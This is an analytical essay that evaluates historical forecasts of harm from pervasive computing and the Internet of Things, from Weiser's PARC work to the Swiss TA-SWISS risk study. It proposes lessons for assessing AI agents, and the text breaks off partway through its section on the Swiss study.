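# Which harms of pervasive computing were foreseen, which were missed, and what that suggests about AI agents

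## What pervasive computing was, and how to judge a forecast of harm

Pervasive computing, also called ubiquitous computing or ambient intelligence, means computers built into everyday objects and places and linked by networks. It reached the market largely as the Internet of Things (IoT), which connects everyday devices such as televisions, doorbells, thermostats and cars to the internet. The idea took shape in the late 1980s at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), and its best-known statement is *The Computer for the 21st Century*, a 1991 *Scientific American* article by PARC's Mark Weiser. From then on, researchers, governments and critics tried to predict what would go wrong. Their oldest warnings have had thirty-five years to come true, and their newest more than ten.

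### From PARC to the Internet of Things

Weiser, Gold and Brown (1999) recalled in *The origins of ubiquitous computing research at PARC in the late 1980s* that in late 1987 members of PARC's Electronics and Imaging Laboratory proposed a flat, wall-sized computer display that people might also write on with an electronic pen. The proposal soon drew in other laboratories. It also connected with the work of PARC anthropologists, led by Lucy Suchman, who were observing how people used technology rather than how they claimed to use it. A programme in ubiquitous computing followed in early 1988. Its founders at first conceived it only as an answer to the personal computer, which they thought too complex, demanding of attention, isolating and dominant on the desk. They wanted to put computing back into the background.

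Researchers at PARC built machines in three sizes: the LiveBoard for the wall, the book-sized ParcPad, and the ParcTab, which fitted in a palm. Roy Want added the electronic badge system he had developed for Olivetti. The network tracked where each device was, who owned it and how people were using it. By 1994 the system worked well enough for everyday use inside PARC. Staff put a ParcTab on the coffee pot so that whoever made a fresh pot could press a button to send a message to everyone's screen.

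Once the system was running, its builders ran into an unexpected problem, which newspapers reported as Big Brother coming to the office. Weiser and his co-authors thought the problem was control rather than privacy, the usual word for it. When computers are numerous and invisible, people can hardly tell where information is going, which part has broken, or what will happen if they simply walk into a room. In 1999 they still considered this one of the field's major open questions.

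Other names followed. IBM popularised "pervasive computing", which at first focused more on systems, according to Aylett and Quigley (2015) in *The Broken Dream of Pervasive Sentient Ambient Calm Invisible Ubiquitous Computing*, though they now treat it as a synonym of "ubiquitous". The European Commission long preferred "ambient intelligence", a term intended to put people's needs ahead of technical possibilities, according to *Ubiquitous Computing*, a report to the German parliament by Friedewald, Raabe and colleagues (2009). *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010*, compiled by Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues (2001), presents stories of ordinary life in that year that a research institute of the Commission developed with 35 experts. For Da Costa and Punie, in *Ambient Intelligence in Everyday Life*, the phrase stood for user-friendliness, the empowerment of users and support for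 human contact. Aylett and Quigley describe it as a concern with computers that silently predict what people want and attend to it. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, since a house that guesses its occupants' wishes leaves them less to decide. The German government adopted "Internet of Things" and had business and industry in mind more than consumers.

Friedewald and colleagues call the differences between the labels academic. Ronzani, in *The Battle of Concepts*, followed three of the names through the mass media, where they competed with one another although journalists mostly described them alike. Aylett and Quigley repeat a suggestion that rival research groups coined names partly to claim priority. A warning about ambient intelligence can therefore fairly count as a warning about the Internet of Things. The emphasis of each label may still have influenced what people worried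 about, because someone who pictures a house that anticipates wishes will think of different dangers from someone who pictures radio tags on pallets.

### What reached people

People mostly got phones. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 84 per cent of the world's population aged ten and over own a mobile phone. Weiser said in 1991 that he meant more than portable computers, because even the best of them "still focuses attention on a single box". He expected small, disposable devices that belonged to nobody in particular. *What next, Ubicomp?* (Abowd, 2012), which is otherwise full of praise for Weiser's foresight, concedes that the smartphone is a clear counterexample. PARC's own hardware had little commercial success. Xerox sold only hundreds of LiveBoards, through a subsidiary that it closed in 1998.

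The household devices came later and in great numbers. According to Transforma Insights' *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025* (2026), 21 billion IoT devices were active at the end of 2025, and consumers had almost 60 per cent of them. The large groups in the firm's forecasts include connected televisions and smart speakers, portable electronics, and building lighting and automation. Cars with factory-fitted connections are among the products that bring in the most revenue.

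In the PARC experiment, one employer ran the network, and the people in the building were its staff. A household today has products from many companies, and relatives, lodgers and visitors use them or walk past them without having agreed to anything. A forecaster who reasoned from the office could therefore describe the technology quite accurately and still be wrong about who would be affected.

### Harms, forecasts and verdicts

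A harm is damage that people suffer because of the technology, or that the technology makes much easier to inflict. Harms include injury, loss of money, loss of privacy, loss of control over one's own home, and damage to the environment. Disappointment does not count as a harm, which excludes Aylett and Quigley's complaint that computers never became calm and unobtrusive as Weiser had hoped.

A forecast of harm is a published statement, made before the event, that a harm will or could follow. Including "could" makes the definition broad. It covers Da Costa and Punie's warning that ambient intelligence could become a further source of exclusion if most people found it useless or hard to access. Friedewald and colleagues expected radio tags on goods to make retail more efficient, and named small specialist shops and workers with low qualifications as the likely losers. This is a better forecast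 because it specifies a cause and who would be harmed. In the same study, they also described the environmental consequences of making and discarding millions of such tags as still unknown. Publishing an open question like this is useful, but nobody can later judge it right or wrong.

Five questions go to every forecast:

1. Did the forecaster name the harm?
2. Did the forecaster describe, at least roughly, how it would arise?
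3. Did the forecaster identify who would suffer?
4. Did the forecaster indicate how large it would be?
5. Did the forecaster say when?

The first three determine how a harm is classified. The forecast sample is a fixed set of warnings and assessments from 1991 to 2015. A harm was *foreseen* if the sample described it, roughly how it would come about, and who would suffer. It was *foreseen in part* if the sample described it but was wrong about, or left out, how it would come about or who would suffer. It was *missed* if it occurred and nothing in the sample described it. A *false alarm* is a harm that someone forecast but that good later evidence counts against. A lack of evidence is not enough, so a forecast that nobody has checked stays open.

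The verdict on a warning leaves out the size and date it predicted, because a warning can be wrong about both and still be worth heeding. The industry's growth predictions are an example. Early expectations were as high as 50 billion devices on cellular networks alone by 2020, according to IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025). The actual figure for 2024, across every kind of connection, was 18.5 billion, and the analysts now expect the total to pass 50 billion by 2035. Anyone who had prepared for a world crowded with connected devices would still have been right to do so, despite having the year wrong. Forecasters can do much better when they have a running count to extend. In 2018 the research firm IoT Analytics predicted a total for 2025 that was only about 400 million above the 21.1 billion that IoT Analytics (2026) later reported, an error of about 2 per cent. No such count exists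 for a harm that has not yet happened, so it is easier to forgive a forecast for being vague about the harm's size than about who will be harmed.

The sixth question is whether anyone acted on the warning. Unlike the other five, it tests the audience rather than the forecaster, since a forecast can be excellent even if people ignore it. If manufacturers heed a warning and fix the fault, the harm never arrives and the forecast looks like a false alarm. Anyone judging such a forecast therefore has to check whether the danger was imaginary or somebody removed it.

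### An invented example

Suppose that in 2005 a forecaster writes only that smart refrigerators will be hacked. Ten years later, criminals take over several thousand of them and use them to send junk mail to strangers. The refrigerators keep cooling, and their owners notice nothing.

| Question | The forecast of 2005 | The event |
|---|---|---|
| What harm? | Refrigerators will be hacked | Criminals hijack refrigerators and send spam |
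| How does it arise? | By a break-in; nothing on its purpose | Intruders use the refrigerators' internet connections to send mail |
| Who suffers? | Silent; most readers would think of the owner | Strangers who receive the mail |
| How large? | Silent | Several thousand machines |
| When? | Silent | Ten years later |

This harm counts as "foreseen in part". The forecaster named the break-in but described only half of how it would lead to the damage, and did not mention the victims.

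The gap matters in practice because a manufacturer who took the forecast seriously in 2005 would probably have tried to protect the owner, for example with an alarm for spoiled food or a lock on the temperature setting. Neither would have stopped any of the messages sent to strangers. The strangers suffered a bystander harm, one that falls on people who neither bought nor used the product. Such harms are hard to correct through the market because buyers have no reason to complain to the seller. The forecast would have received the full verdict, even without a number or a date, if it had added that hijacked appliances would trouble people other than their owners. The table doesn't answer the sixth question, which would require finding out whether refrigerator makers changed anything after 2005.

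Whether a harm counts as foreseen depends on how specifically it is described. Every harm was foreseen if a forecast of "security problems" is enough, and none was if the forecast had to name a particular model of refrigerator. The description should include only details that would have changed the precautions needed. For a hijacked machine, that includes whether the hijacking harms the owner or a stranger, but not whether the machine is a refrigerator or a kettle, since the remedy is the same for both appliances.

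### Two traps, and the forecast sample

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know how something turned out, to think that it was predictable all along. A reader who remembers the refrigerators, the spam and the strangers will read them into any earlier sentence about insecure appliances. Aylett and Quigley compare reading Weiser to consulting Nostradamus, because it is easy to pick out the predictions that fit. Their own disagreement with Abowd is an example. Abowd judged that many of Weiser's predictions had come true, most clearly the spread of connected devices in different sizes. Aylett and Quigley agree that computers have become smaller, connected and ubiquitous, but call the dream broken because the devices keep distracting people. The two sides largely agree on the facts but judge Weiser by different parts of his article. Asking the same questions of each forecast, and answering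 them only from its text, leaves less room for such selective reading.

The other trap is the number of predictions. So many people wrote about the future of computers over a quarter of a century that a patient search through novels, conference talks and newspaper columns would turn up a warning of almost any harm. Finding one therefore proves nothing without a basis for comparison. Aylett and Quigley make the same objection to a claim about their own field, that 47 per cent of the papers at its main conference from 2001 to 2004 dwelt on the near future. They looked at twelve papers from a general conference on human-computer interaction and found similar language in five of them, or 42 per cent.

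For these reasons, the forecast sample is limited to two kinds of document: warnings that designers, security researchers and legal scholars published between 1991 and 2008, and risk assessments and expert consultations that governments and other institutions commissioned between 2002 and 2015. A manufacturer or a minister could reasonably have been expected to consult these writers. The sample excludes fiction and stray remarks in the press. A document is included because of who wrote it and for what purpose, never because one passage in it came true, and its failed warnings count along with its successful ones. Each warning is recorded with its date, because a 2014 warning about something newspapers had already reported in 2013 is not a forecast.

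Under this rule, "missed" means only that these writers missed the harm, and some engineer or novelist may well have foreseen it. The rule also doesn't remove hindsight, because whoever chooses the sample today already knows how things turned out. But it does stop anyone from adding an overlooked writer who foresaw a harm whenever the score looks poor.

### Why compare AI agents

An AI agent is software run by an AI model that plans and takes actions with tools, often through a user's accounts. People hand agents much the same work they were expected to hand to pervasive computing. Friedewald and colleagues listed recognising repetitive tasks and carrying them out without the user's intervention as one of the defining features of ubiquitous computing. The builders at PARC were troubled by how hard it was to know what controlled what and what an action would set off. The same difficulty arises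 when an agent reads a person's mail and spends that person's money out of sight.

Researchers and governments are again listing what could go wrong, this time with AI agents. Most of these forecasts are too recent to judge, but those about pervasive computing are old enough. If the writers of the older forecasts repeatedly overlooked the same kind of victim or route to harm, we can check whether the lists for agents omit it too. This only works where the two technologies fail in similar ways, and they clearly differ in one respect, because a thermostat follows a fixed program while an agent works out its next step as it goes.

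## Warnings from designers, security researchers and legal scholars, 1991 to 2008

Before 2008 there was very little pervasive computing to study, so the designers, security researchers and legal scholars in the forecast sample worked from prototypes in their own buildings, a few court cases and their knowledge of older machines. They could argue that a design would allow some harm, but they had no way to count how often it happened.

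### Weiser's fears and hopes

Near the end of *The Computer for the 21st Century*, Mark Weiser warned that hundreds of networked computers in every room, all able to sense the people nearby, could "make totalitarianism up to now seem like sheerest anarchy". A single rogue device might record everything that happened in the room. Bosses, subordinates, overzealous officials and marketing firms could also misuse the records that allowed telephone calls to follow people around a building.

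Weiser's main remedy was encryption. If engineers built it in from the outset, it would protect messages between devices and stored personal information. Customers could use "digital pseudonyms" instead of handing over card numbers and addresses. Weiser thought a well-made system might even protect privacy better than existing systems did in 1991.

Encryption addresses only part of this danger. It stops eavesdroppers, but the employer who runs the badge system can still read its records, and so can officials who order the employer to hand them over. An employer who uses the records to harass an employee commits authorised misuse, meaning harm done by someone with legitimate access. Weiser named the people who might do this, but the encryption he proposed protects only against outsiders.

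He was also much less worried about surveillance at home. The article follows an imaginary office worker, Sal, through her day. Her bedroom windows display electronic trails of her neighbours' comings and goings, which make her feel cosy in her street. She can also see when her children got up, and nobody in the story minds being tracked.

By 1995 Weiser expected less from engineering. In *The Technologist's Responsibilities and Social Change* (1995), a reply to critics, he recalled that people had asked what would have happened if Nazi Germany had had a ubiquitous computing system, and that some of his colleagues had stopped working on the technology. He proposed that inventors of socially dangerous technology build in every safeguard they can imagine and tell the world that they are doing something dangerous. The public warning was necessary, he argued, because engineers can rarely build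 a safeguard that nobody can remove. Only people's commitment, backed if need be by laws and customs, would keep the safeguards in place.

Weiser thought the most important benefit of pervasive computing would be relief from information overload. He predicted that using computers that fit into human surroundings would be as refreshing as a walk in the woods. This prediction gave his readers no reason to prepare for devices that distract people, and the evidence of that harm came later.

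### Intrusion by accident

Bellotti and Sellen (1993), in *Design for Privacy in Ubiquitous Computing Environments*, expected accidental invasions of privacy to be much more common than deliberate ones. They drew on RAVE, a system that put a camera, monitor, microphone and loudspeaker in every office at EuroPARC, Xerox's research laboratory in Cambridge, England. Staff could use it to look into a colleague's office for a few seconds, make a video call, or leave a two-way connection open for long periods.

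The trouble was that these connections removed cues that people rely on face to face. When a colleague on a long connection switched off his camera, the person at the other end easily forgot that he could still see her. Bellotti and Sellen wanted designers to restore what was missing through *feedback*, which tells people what information a system captures about them and who receives it, and *control*, which lets them decide what they give out and to whom. They applied both ideas to four aspects of a system:

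| Aspect | Feedback | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | When the system picks up information about me, and what kind | When I give out information, and when I don't |
| Construction | What happens to the information inside the system | How the system may store, process or combine it |
| Accessibility | Which people and programs have access | Whom and what I allow to have access |
| Purposes | What people want it for, which I may have to guess | No technical control, only social pressure |

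In the last row, Bellotti and Sellen concede that no setting can prevent someone who is allowed to see an image from misusing it. They concentrated on interface design and treated deliberate abuse as a separate class of problem, which law, custom and security research would have to restrain.

They did consider people who had never chosen to use the system. EuroPARC had a camera in its common room, where visitors spent much of their time. Staff first put it inside the head of a mannequin called Toby, but some visitors thought it was being hidden deliberately, so staff moved it to Toby's shoulder. A monitor next to the camera showed passers-by how they looked on screen, but not who was watching or when. Regular staff were mostly untroubled, but the authors thought newcomers might feel differently.

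Marc Langheinrich's *Privacy by Design* (2001) extended the argument beyond the office. Langheinrich, who worked at ETH Zurich, started from data-protection law, particularly the principles behind the US Privacy Act of 1974 and a European directive of 1995. He derived six principles for designers: notice; choice and consent; anonymity or pseudonymity; proximity and locality; adequate security; and access and recourse, which let people see their data and seek redress. In one of his examples, a woman owns a coffee cup that records conversations. She accidentally leaves it in a colleague's office and discovers that evening that the colleague has spent most of the day gossiping about her.

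Langheinrich had the most difficulty with consent. A pedestrian can't press an OK button for each of the hundreds of devices along a busy street. He thought that making visitors accept unreasonable tracking or stay out of a public building was close to blackmail, so he wanted buildings to let one visitor switch tracking off without disabling it for everyone else. The P2P Foundation's *Ethical Guidelines for Ubiquitous Computing* likewise reject web-style consent as unrealistic where sensors constantly gather information, and call for systems that can identify themselves, as military equipment does to friendly forces.

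Langheinrich proposed proximity and locality as fallbacks where notice and consent proved impractical. Under proximity, a recording cup works only while its owner is present. Under locality, information stays in the building where it was collected, and anybody physically there can ask for it without further checks. Both rules keep out distant strangers, but they do much less for someone whose adversary lives in the same house and may well own the cup. Langheinrich expected professional spying to continue and aimed only to prevent accidents and help people who were willing to respect one another's privacy. He also did not believe that solving security would automatically bring privacy.

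Two years later he was among the writers of a much wider survey, Bohn, Coroamă and colleagues, in *Disappearing Computers Everywhere* (2003). To explain why people feel violated, they borrowed an idea from Gary Marx, a professor emeritus at MIT. People rely on certain borders around what others can learn about them, and they object when information crosses one. Marx distinguished four:

- *Natural borders* are physical limits on observation, such as walls, clothing, darkness and sealed letters. A sensor that reports what happens behind a closed door crosses one.
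- *Social borders* are expectations of confidentiality that go with a role, such as doctor, colleague or relative. An electronic family noticeboard crosses one if a mother reads a message meant for her daughter's sister.
- *Spatial or temporal borders* separate parts of a life, for example a wild adolescence from later fatherhood, or workmates from friends in a bar. Consumer profiles can join what people wanted to keep apart.
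- *Borders due to ephemeral or transitory effects* protect the passing remark that a speaker hopes others will forget. A wearable recorder can play it back years later.

This scheme is broader than Weiser's list of bosses and officials, since relatives and friends can cross a border as easily as a government can. Yet the survey's family examples are mishaps that end in embarrassment. In one, somebody tells grandma that she will spend the weekend alone, and a household log then reveals a visiting friend. Bohn and his co-authors came close to describing misuse by people with authorised access at home, but they did not consider a relative who reads the log to control someone. They were more alarmed by the police, who might persuade makers of home automation to build in a search function and then search many homes at once for a suspicious pattern of behaviour.

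### Whom a device should obey

The security researchers Stajano and Anderson, in *The Resurrecting Duckling* (1999), thought it misleading to treat eavesdropping as the main danger of wireless devices, because a device that doesn't work is useless, and one that accepts commands from the wrong person can't keep data confidential anyway. Their example was a small wireless thermometer that might be used in a hospital, a factory or a weather station.

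Ordinary authentication, in which computers check whom they are dealing with, does not work on such a device. Computers on an office network can use a central server to confirm an identity, but two devices that connect by radio may have no server within reach. The thermometer's processor is probably too weak for public-key cryptography, which would let two devices with no prior connection agree on a secret. Even with a better processor, a doctor who takes one of ten identical thermometers out of a bowl of disinfectant could not be sure that her palmtop computer had connected to the one in her hand.

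Ownership also changes. A householder wants a new appliance to obey her and never a burglar with a remote control from the same shop. When she sells the appliance, it has to obey the buyer. Stajano and Anderson took their solution from ducklings, which follow the first moving, sounding object they see after hatching:

1. The device leaves the factory without an owner.
2. The first party to send it a secret key becomes its owner. The safest method is to touch the device with an electrical contact, which leaves no doubt about which two machines are involved.
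3. From then on the device obeys only the holder of that key.
4. The device "dies" when it erases the key and its owner's data. The trigger can be a finished task, such as the thermometer's return to the disinfectant, or a time limit. For goods worth stealing it should be a command that only the owner can give.
5. The device is then ownerless again and accepts the next key.

The rule requires some resistance to tampering, so that a thief can't force the device to forget its owner, and a plan for lost keys. Stajano and Anderson were suspicious of the obvious plan, giving the manufacturer a master password, because the manufacturer could then take over any device and would have to keep a register of everyone's possessions. They added that car makers, who profit from sales, often have little incentive to make cars hard to steal. They preferred that owners keep a copy of the key themselves or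 leave it with people they trust, as many do with house keys.

Each device has one master at a time under this rule. That works for a thermometer, but in a shared home it gives power over everyone else who lives there to whoever set up the locks and lights.

The paper's best-known attack drains a device's battery. Small wireless devices sleep most of the time and wake occasionally to listen. An attacker can keep sending otherwise legitimate requests until the battery is flat, which Stajano and Anderson called "sleep deprivation torture". This is a denial-of-service attack, which makes a service unusable, usually by flooding it with traffic. In this version, the attacker can leave once the battery is empty, and the device stays dead. Blacklisting the source would use scarce memory, and the attacker could come by several routes. Stajano and Anderson advised designers to reserve energy for the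 device's main job, such as an hourly report to the weather service, and to answer strangers only with what is left.

Here the attack harms the device and the owner who needs it. The paper also describes a sensor that an intruder has altered to send false readings to a fire alarm, which would endanger the people relying on it. Neither attacker uses the device against strangers elsewhere on the internet, so a manufacturer who read the paper would have thought about protecting customers. But making a device obey only its owner also makes it harder to hijack for an attack on somebody else, so the precaution helps against more than the dangers described.

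### Products that fail, decide and charge

Much of the survey by Bohn and colleagues covers problems that involve no spies or hackers, and the first is what happens when background computers break. A caller who hears no dialling tone knows at once that the telephone is faulty, but people may not notice when a computer they have been encouraged to forget stops working. If that computer monitors a high-risk patient, the patient may get no help in an emergency. Tiny devices also have no room for spare components. Bohn and colleagues recommended having independent ways of doing the same job, such as several kinds of wireless connection.

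They also saw problems with delegating decisions to machines. A car might refuse to open its doors because the driver had stopped in a no-parking zone, even outside a hospital during an emergency, so drivers would need a manual override. If people rented theatre seats, clothes and books for exactly as long as they used them, each person would accumulate thousands of tiny contracts and payments. Nobody could realistically check them by hand or work out which charges were wrong. They considered it an open question who would be liable for an automatic purchase.

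They were most specific about business. A furniture dealer might collect a fee whenever someone sat on a sofa. Car insurers might set premiums by how, when and where people drove, and drivers who refused monitoring would have to pay considerably more, leaving low earners little choice. A talking doll might beg for new clothes advertised on television and report a child's other toys to the manufacturer. Products might stop being "loyal" to their users and instead enforce the rules of insurers, manufacturers or courts. An electronic book might become unreadable whenever its owner could not reach a licence server.

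For each of these, the survey identifies a harm, its cause and who would suffer from it. It is vaguer about the environment. It expects billions of chips from supermarket goods to end up in household rubbish, but it describes the overall environmental effect as hard to predict and ranks it below the economic and social consequences. Swiss and European assessors later examined waste more closely.

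### Control after the sale

In Chapter 5 of *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2008) gave a clear early account of the power makers keep over products they have sold. He called these products "tethered appliances". They are appliances because they are easy to use and hard to tinker with, and tethered because the vendor can change them remotely long after the sale. Unlike a toaster, a tethered appliance can gain or lose features overnight, so in Zittrain's view people effectively rent such machines even when they have paid in full.

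Zittrain's main example was a case already in the courts. The video recorder company TiVo had won a patent suit in Texas against EchoStar, a satellite television distributor. In August 2006 the court gave EchoStar thirty days to disable the recording function in millions of infringing boxes in customers' homes, exempting only 192,708. The court could order this only because the boxes regularly contacted EchoStar for new software, so an update could disable recording. EchoStar appealed, and the order was on hold when Zittrain wrote. The case was stronger evidence than a hypothetical example because a court had issued such an order, but no customer had yet lost a recorder.

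Zittrain described three ways to exercise this power. A maker can design a product to prevent certain uses. Microsoft's Zune player, for example, let owners share songs with one another for only three plays or three days. A court can order a change later, as in the EchoStar case. An authority can also use the product for surveillance. The FBI had secretly ordered at least one car maker to switch on a car's built-in microphone so that agents could listen to the occupants.

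In all three, Zittrain worried most about the regulator. Any government, whether a democracy or a dictatorship, can easily control millions of owners by controlling a few manufacturers. But Stanford CIS (2010), a research centre at Stanford's law school, noted that scholars including Elizabeth Joh and Edward Cheng had argued for more regulation through design, because it could be more effective or less discriminatory. A speed bump, for example, slows every driver, whatever a police officer might think of them. This partly answers Zittrain's fear of perfect law enforcement, but it doesn't help a customer whose recorder stops working because of a patent dispute between two companies.

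Commercial motives are clearer in *Chapter 8*, where Zittrain warned that a tethered product can have built-in limits on customers that take effect only when the company's business model changes. Customers who have stored their photographs or e-mail with one company may be unable to leave. Such lock-in, or dependence on a supplier that is hard to leave, lets the supplier change terms, charge more or end the service. Zittrain proposed that companies state whether customers can take their data elsewhere, and that the law give them a right to do so in some cases. He also had in mind services that suddenly go offline.

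A right to retrieve data solves only part of this problem, because it lets owners recover their photographs but doesn't make a camera work again after its maker has switched off the server. Zittrain had foreseen how owners would lose control of their equipment, but his remedy mainly covered their files, and actual shutdowns would later test whether that was enough.

He also saw an awkward link between security and control. People were moving to tethered appliances partly because viruses and bad software had made personal computers unreliable, and a vendor that can update a device can repair it. Stajano and Anderson wanted to keep the manufacturer's master key out of the home, but without some remote access, the manufacturer can't easily fix a flaw it discovers after the sale.

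### The criticism from Weiser's papers

Sun-ha Hong, who read Weiser's papers at Stanford, concluded in *Technofutures in Stasis* (2021) that the promoters of Weiser's vision in the 1990s had concentrated on the convenience of an individual user, usually a white-collar worker like Sal, and had systematically left out unequal power and the commercial incentive to collect data. The papers include a handwritten note from 1991 in which a colleague told Weiser that his draft for *Scientific American* should at least acknowledge privacy. Hong found that the published article did so "but barely".

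The criticism about power is too strong when applied to Weiser's own writing. In 1991 he named employers, officials and marketers as possible abusers. In 1995 he wrote an essay, which Hong does not cite, about the charge that he was building a tool for tracking and controlling people. Hong also reports that Weiser rejected the idea of computers magically meeting people's desires, and that newspapers were asking about workplace surveillance as early as 1992. Power was discussed, though it was a small part of the vision that PARC presented to the public.

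Hong is largely right about Weiser on money. The marketing firms in the 1991 article exploit records that exist for the user's convenience, but nobody in it sells a device in order to collect them, and the later essay doesn't raise the possibility either. Leila Takayama's *The motivations of ubiquitous computing* (2017) may explain why. Takayama used the same archive, interviewed people who had influenced Weiser, and found that he was deeply concerned with what life among such computers would be like. Takayama emphasises his concern with attention, the body and relations between people, none of which would naturally have led him to consider how companies make money.

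Hong's criticism applies unevenly to other early texts. Bellotti and Sellen knew about deliberate abuse and set it aside. Langheinrich saw that consent rested on an unequal bargain but said little about profit. In 1999 Stajano and Anderson explicitly distrusted manufacturers' commercial motives, and by 2003 the Zurich group had described a doll that gathers marketing data and an insurer that charges people for refusing to be watched. Hong was criticizing the vision and its promoters, a group that largely excludes these writers. Manufacturers who designed household devices after 2003 could have read about the incentive to spy on customers, even if not in Weiser's work.

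### How far expert argument can go

Some of these warnings followed from a device's design and needed no field data. If a device runs on a small battery and must answer strangers, a stranger can drain the battery, and one demonstration would settle any doubt. A dated publication proves that a manufacturer could have known about a danger, which is what the forecast sample is meant to establish.

Judgements about how often harms would occur are much weaker. Bellotti and Sellen's belief that accidents would outnumber abuses rested largely on experience with systems like RAVE. At EuroPARC, by their own account, people generally did not worry much about privacy. Staff had helped shape the system, trusted one another and were free to ignore it. Hong describes researchers at PARC similarly testing inventions on themselves and looking for problems in their own working day. Such testing is a good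 way to find out that people forget an open video connection, but a poor way to learn what happens to a tenant whose landlord installs the cameras, or to someone who wants to leave the partner who holds the passwords, because neither was likely to be working in the laboratory.

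## Commissioned risk assessments and expert consultations, 2002 to 2015

Researchers who tested pervasive computing on themselves seldom met the people it might hurt. Governments and other institutions could consider a wider range of harms because they could pay doctors, lawyers, engineers and consumer advocates to assess the technology together. But these sponsors also set the question, which strongly influenced which dangers the final report included.

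### A Swiss study of health and the environment

The most methodical attempt came from Switzerland, where TA-SWISS, the country's centre for technology assessment, commissioned a study in 2002 of what pervasive computing might do to human health and the environment. Hilty, Som and Köhler (2004) described their method in *Assessing the Human, Social, and Environmental Risks of Pervasive Computing*. All three worked at Empa, the Swiss federal laboratories for materials testing and research.

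They started from the precautionary principle, which allows action against a possible danger before there is full proof of it. Their example was the gases that damage the ozone layer. Scientists proved the damage only after the hole had appeared.

Two things were uncertain. Nobody knew how quickly people would take up the technology or what they would use it for, so the team made its warnings conditional: if the world comes to resemble a given scenario, a given risk follows. Nor did anyone know whether some of the suspected causes did any harm at all. For these cases the team spoke of a "potential risk", meaning that the mechanism behind the harm may not exist and that, if it does, it will hurt only some of the people exposed. Weak radio waves were the obvious case. The team considered numerical estimates misleading where nobody could say how large the errors were likely to be, and worked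 in three qualitative steps instead:

1. They wrote three scenarios with a ten-year horizon, covering traffic, housing, work and health. In the "cautious" one, industry pushes the technology on reluctant consumers. In the "high-tech" one, people accept and demand everything that is technically and economically feasible. The "average" scenario is a compromise between the two.
2. They held two workshops to list what might go wrong. The first brought together academics from electronic engineering, computer science, medicine, environmental science, the social sciences and ethics. The second drew on interested parties, including consumer organisations, government agencies, the computer and telecommunications industry, and politically committed scientists.
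3. They passed the list through a "risk filter" to find the entries that mattered most.

The workshops produced 23 potential risks: three direct effects on health, eight indirect ones, six social and six environmental. Some were close to the complaints that owners of connected appliances make now. Short innovation cycles and incompatible software often led owners to scrap information technology after only 10 to 50 per cent of its possible lifespan. Hilty and his co-authors feared that this "virtual wear-out" would spread to ordinary objects, so that a household would replace a working refrigerator because it could not use a new network protocol. They anticipated that owners could lose working appliances, but they attributed the loss to technical change rather than to a manufacturer's decision to stop running a service.

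They also thought consumers might lose the freedom to choose. A bank could make its non-computerised services so poor that customers who disliked computers would in practice have to use them, and one company's private standard could come to dominate a market. When something went wrong, victims might be unable to show which program, device or network had caused the damage, so in effect no one could be held liable for harm in a growing part of daily life.

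On computer crime, the team expected intruders to reprogram devices, interfere with them by radio, break in through networks, spread viruses and mount denial-of-service attacks. Embedded computers control physical processes, so these attacks would threaten more than information. The team found it hard to imagine that anyone could keep security at an acceptable level. In every attack they listed, the intruder disables or manipulates the pervasive system but does not use it to attack somebody else.

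### Working the filter

After merging similar entries, the team had 17 risks to score against five criteria:

- *Irreversibility*: would it be practically impossible to return to the earlier state of affairs?
- *Delay*: does the harm appear long after its cause, compared with the speed at which the technology spreads?
- *Voluntariness*: can people choose whether to expose themselves? A high score means that they can't.
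- *Fairness*: do the same people enjoy the benefits and bear the risks? A high score means that they don't.
- *Burden on posterity*: does the technology make it harder for future generations to meet their needs?

The first two rest on a simple argument about choosing under uncertainty. Knowledge usually improves, so it is rational to keep options open and to prefer risks that show themselves early. The team treated voluntariness and fairness as two sides of a single concern, the potential for social conflict, but scored them separately. A risk that did not score high on at least two of the five criteria dropped out. Eight of the 17 rows show how this worked:

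| Potential risk | Irreversible | Delayed | Involuntary | Unfair | Burden on posterity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | High | Medium | High | High | – | Kept |
| Computer crime | High | Medium | High | High | – | Kept |
| Less freedom of choice | High | Medium | High | – | – | Kept |
| Radiation from wireless devices | High | Partially high | Partially high | Partially high | – | Kept |
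| Rapidly rising health costs | High | Medium | Medium | – | – | Kept |
| "Economy of attention begins to dominate culture" | Medium | – | – | – | Low | Dropped |
| More traffic accidents | – | – | Medium | Medium | – | Dropped |
| Health hazards from active implants | – | High | – | – | – | Dropped |

Privacy and computer crime pass easily, with three high scores each. Radiation has only one full "high", so it passes only if "partially high" counts as high. The use of scarce and toxic materials and the energy consumption of the supporting infrastructure also pass only if "partially high" counts.

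Rising health costs fail on either reading, with one high score and two medium ones, yet the team kept them. It grouped them with the loss of free choice and justified both partly by the fairness criterion, although the fairness column is blank for both. Either the scores or the stated reasons must be wrong. The blank may be a mistake in the table, because a high score there would have given health costs the second "high" they needed. The error matters little for health costs themselves, but it shows how much depended on a single entry, since one more "high" would also have been enough to keep implants.

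The score for traffic accidents is even odder. The authors had used car accidents as an example of an irreversible risk of the motor car, yet they left the irreversibility column blank when they scored an increase in accidents caused by computerised driving aids. They had also described software errors with disastrous consequences, and drivers who take more risks because they feel safer, but the risk scored only two mediums and the filter removed it. None of the five criteria covered how badly a harm would hurt people or how many it would reach, so the filter could discard a risk of road deaths and keep an irreversible inconvenience.

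The most instructive of the discarded entries concerned the attention economy. Hilty and colleagues expected that constant access to information would make conscious attention scarce and that advertisers would compete ever harder to exploit it. They judged this moderately hard to reverse but otherwise unremarkable, and discarded it. They kept another entry, on stress from distracting devices such as ringing phones, which received three high scores. The final results therefore included the risk that devices might distract people but omitted the risk that companies might make money by distracting them. The discarded entry was more useful for preventing the harm because it gave a reason why designers might not want to fix the problem.

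Ten of the 17 risks passed the filter, and the team sorted them into five groups: radiation, stress on users, restrictions on free choice, damage to the environment, and the difficulty of holding anyone responsible. Experts decide which risks are relevant before any filter is applied, and this filter could only remove risks from their list. The team admitted that its method, like any other, "cannot guard against ignorance about potential risks" that might later prove the most important. The published descriptions of the two workshops also mention nobody who worked with victims of crime or domestic violence, so a harm known mainly to such people had little chance of getting onto the list.

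### How computer crime became a kind of stress

Loss of privacy and computer crime scored as high as almost any other risk on the list, but the team didn't present either as a main finding. It classed both under stress on the user, along with poor usability and distraction, reasoning that people suffer when they feel watched or fear criminals.

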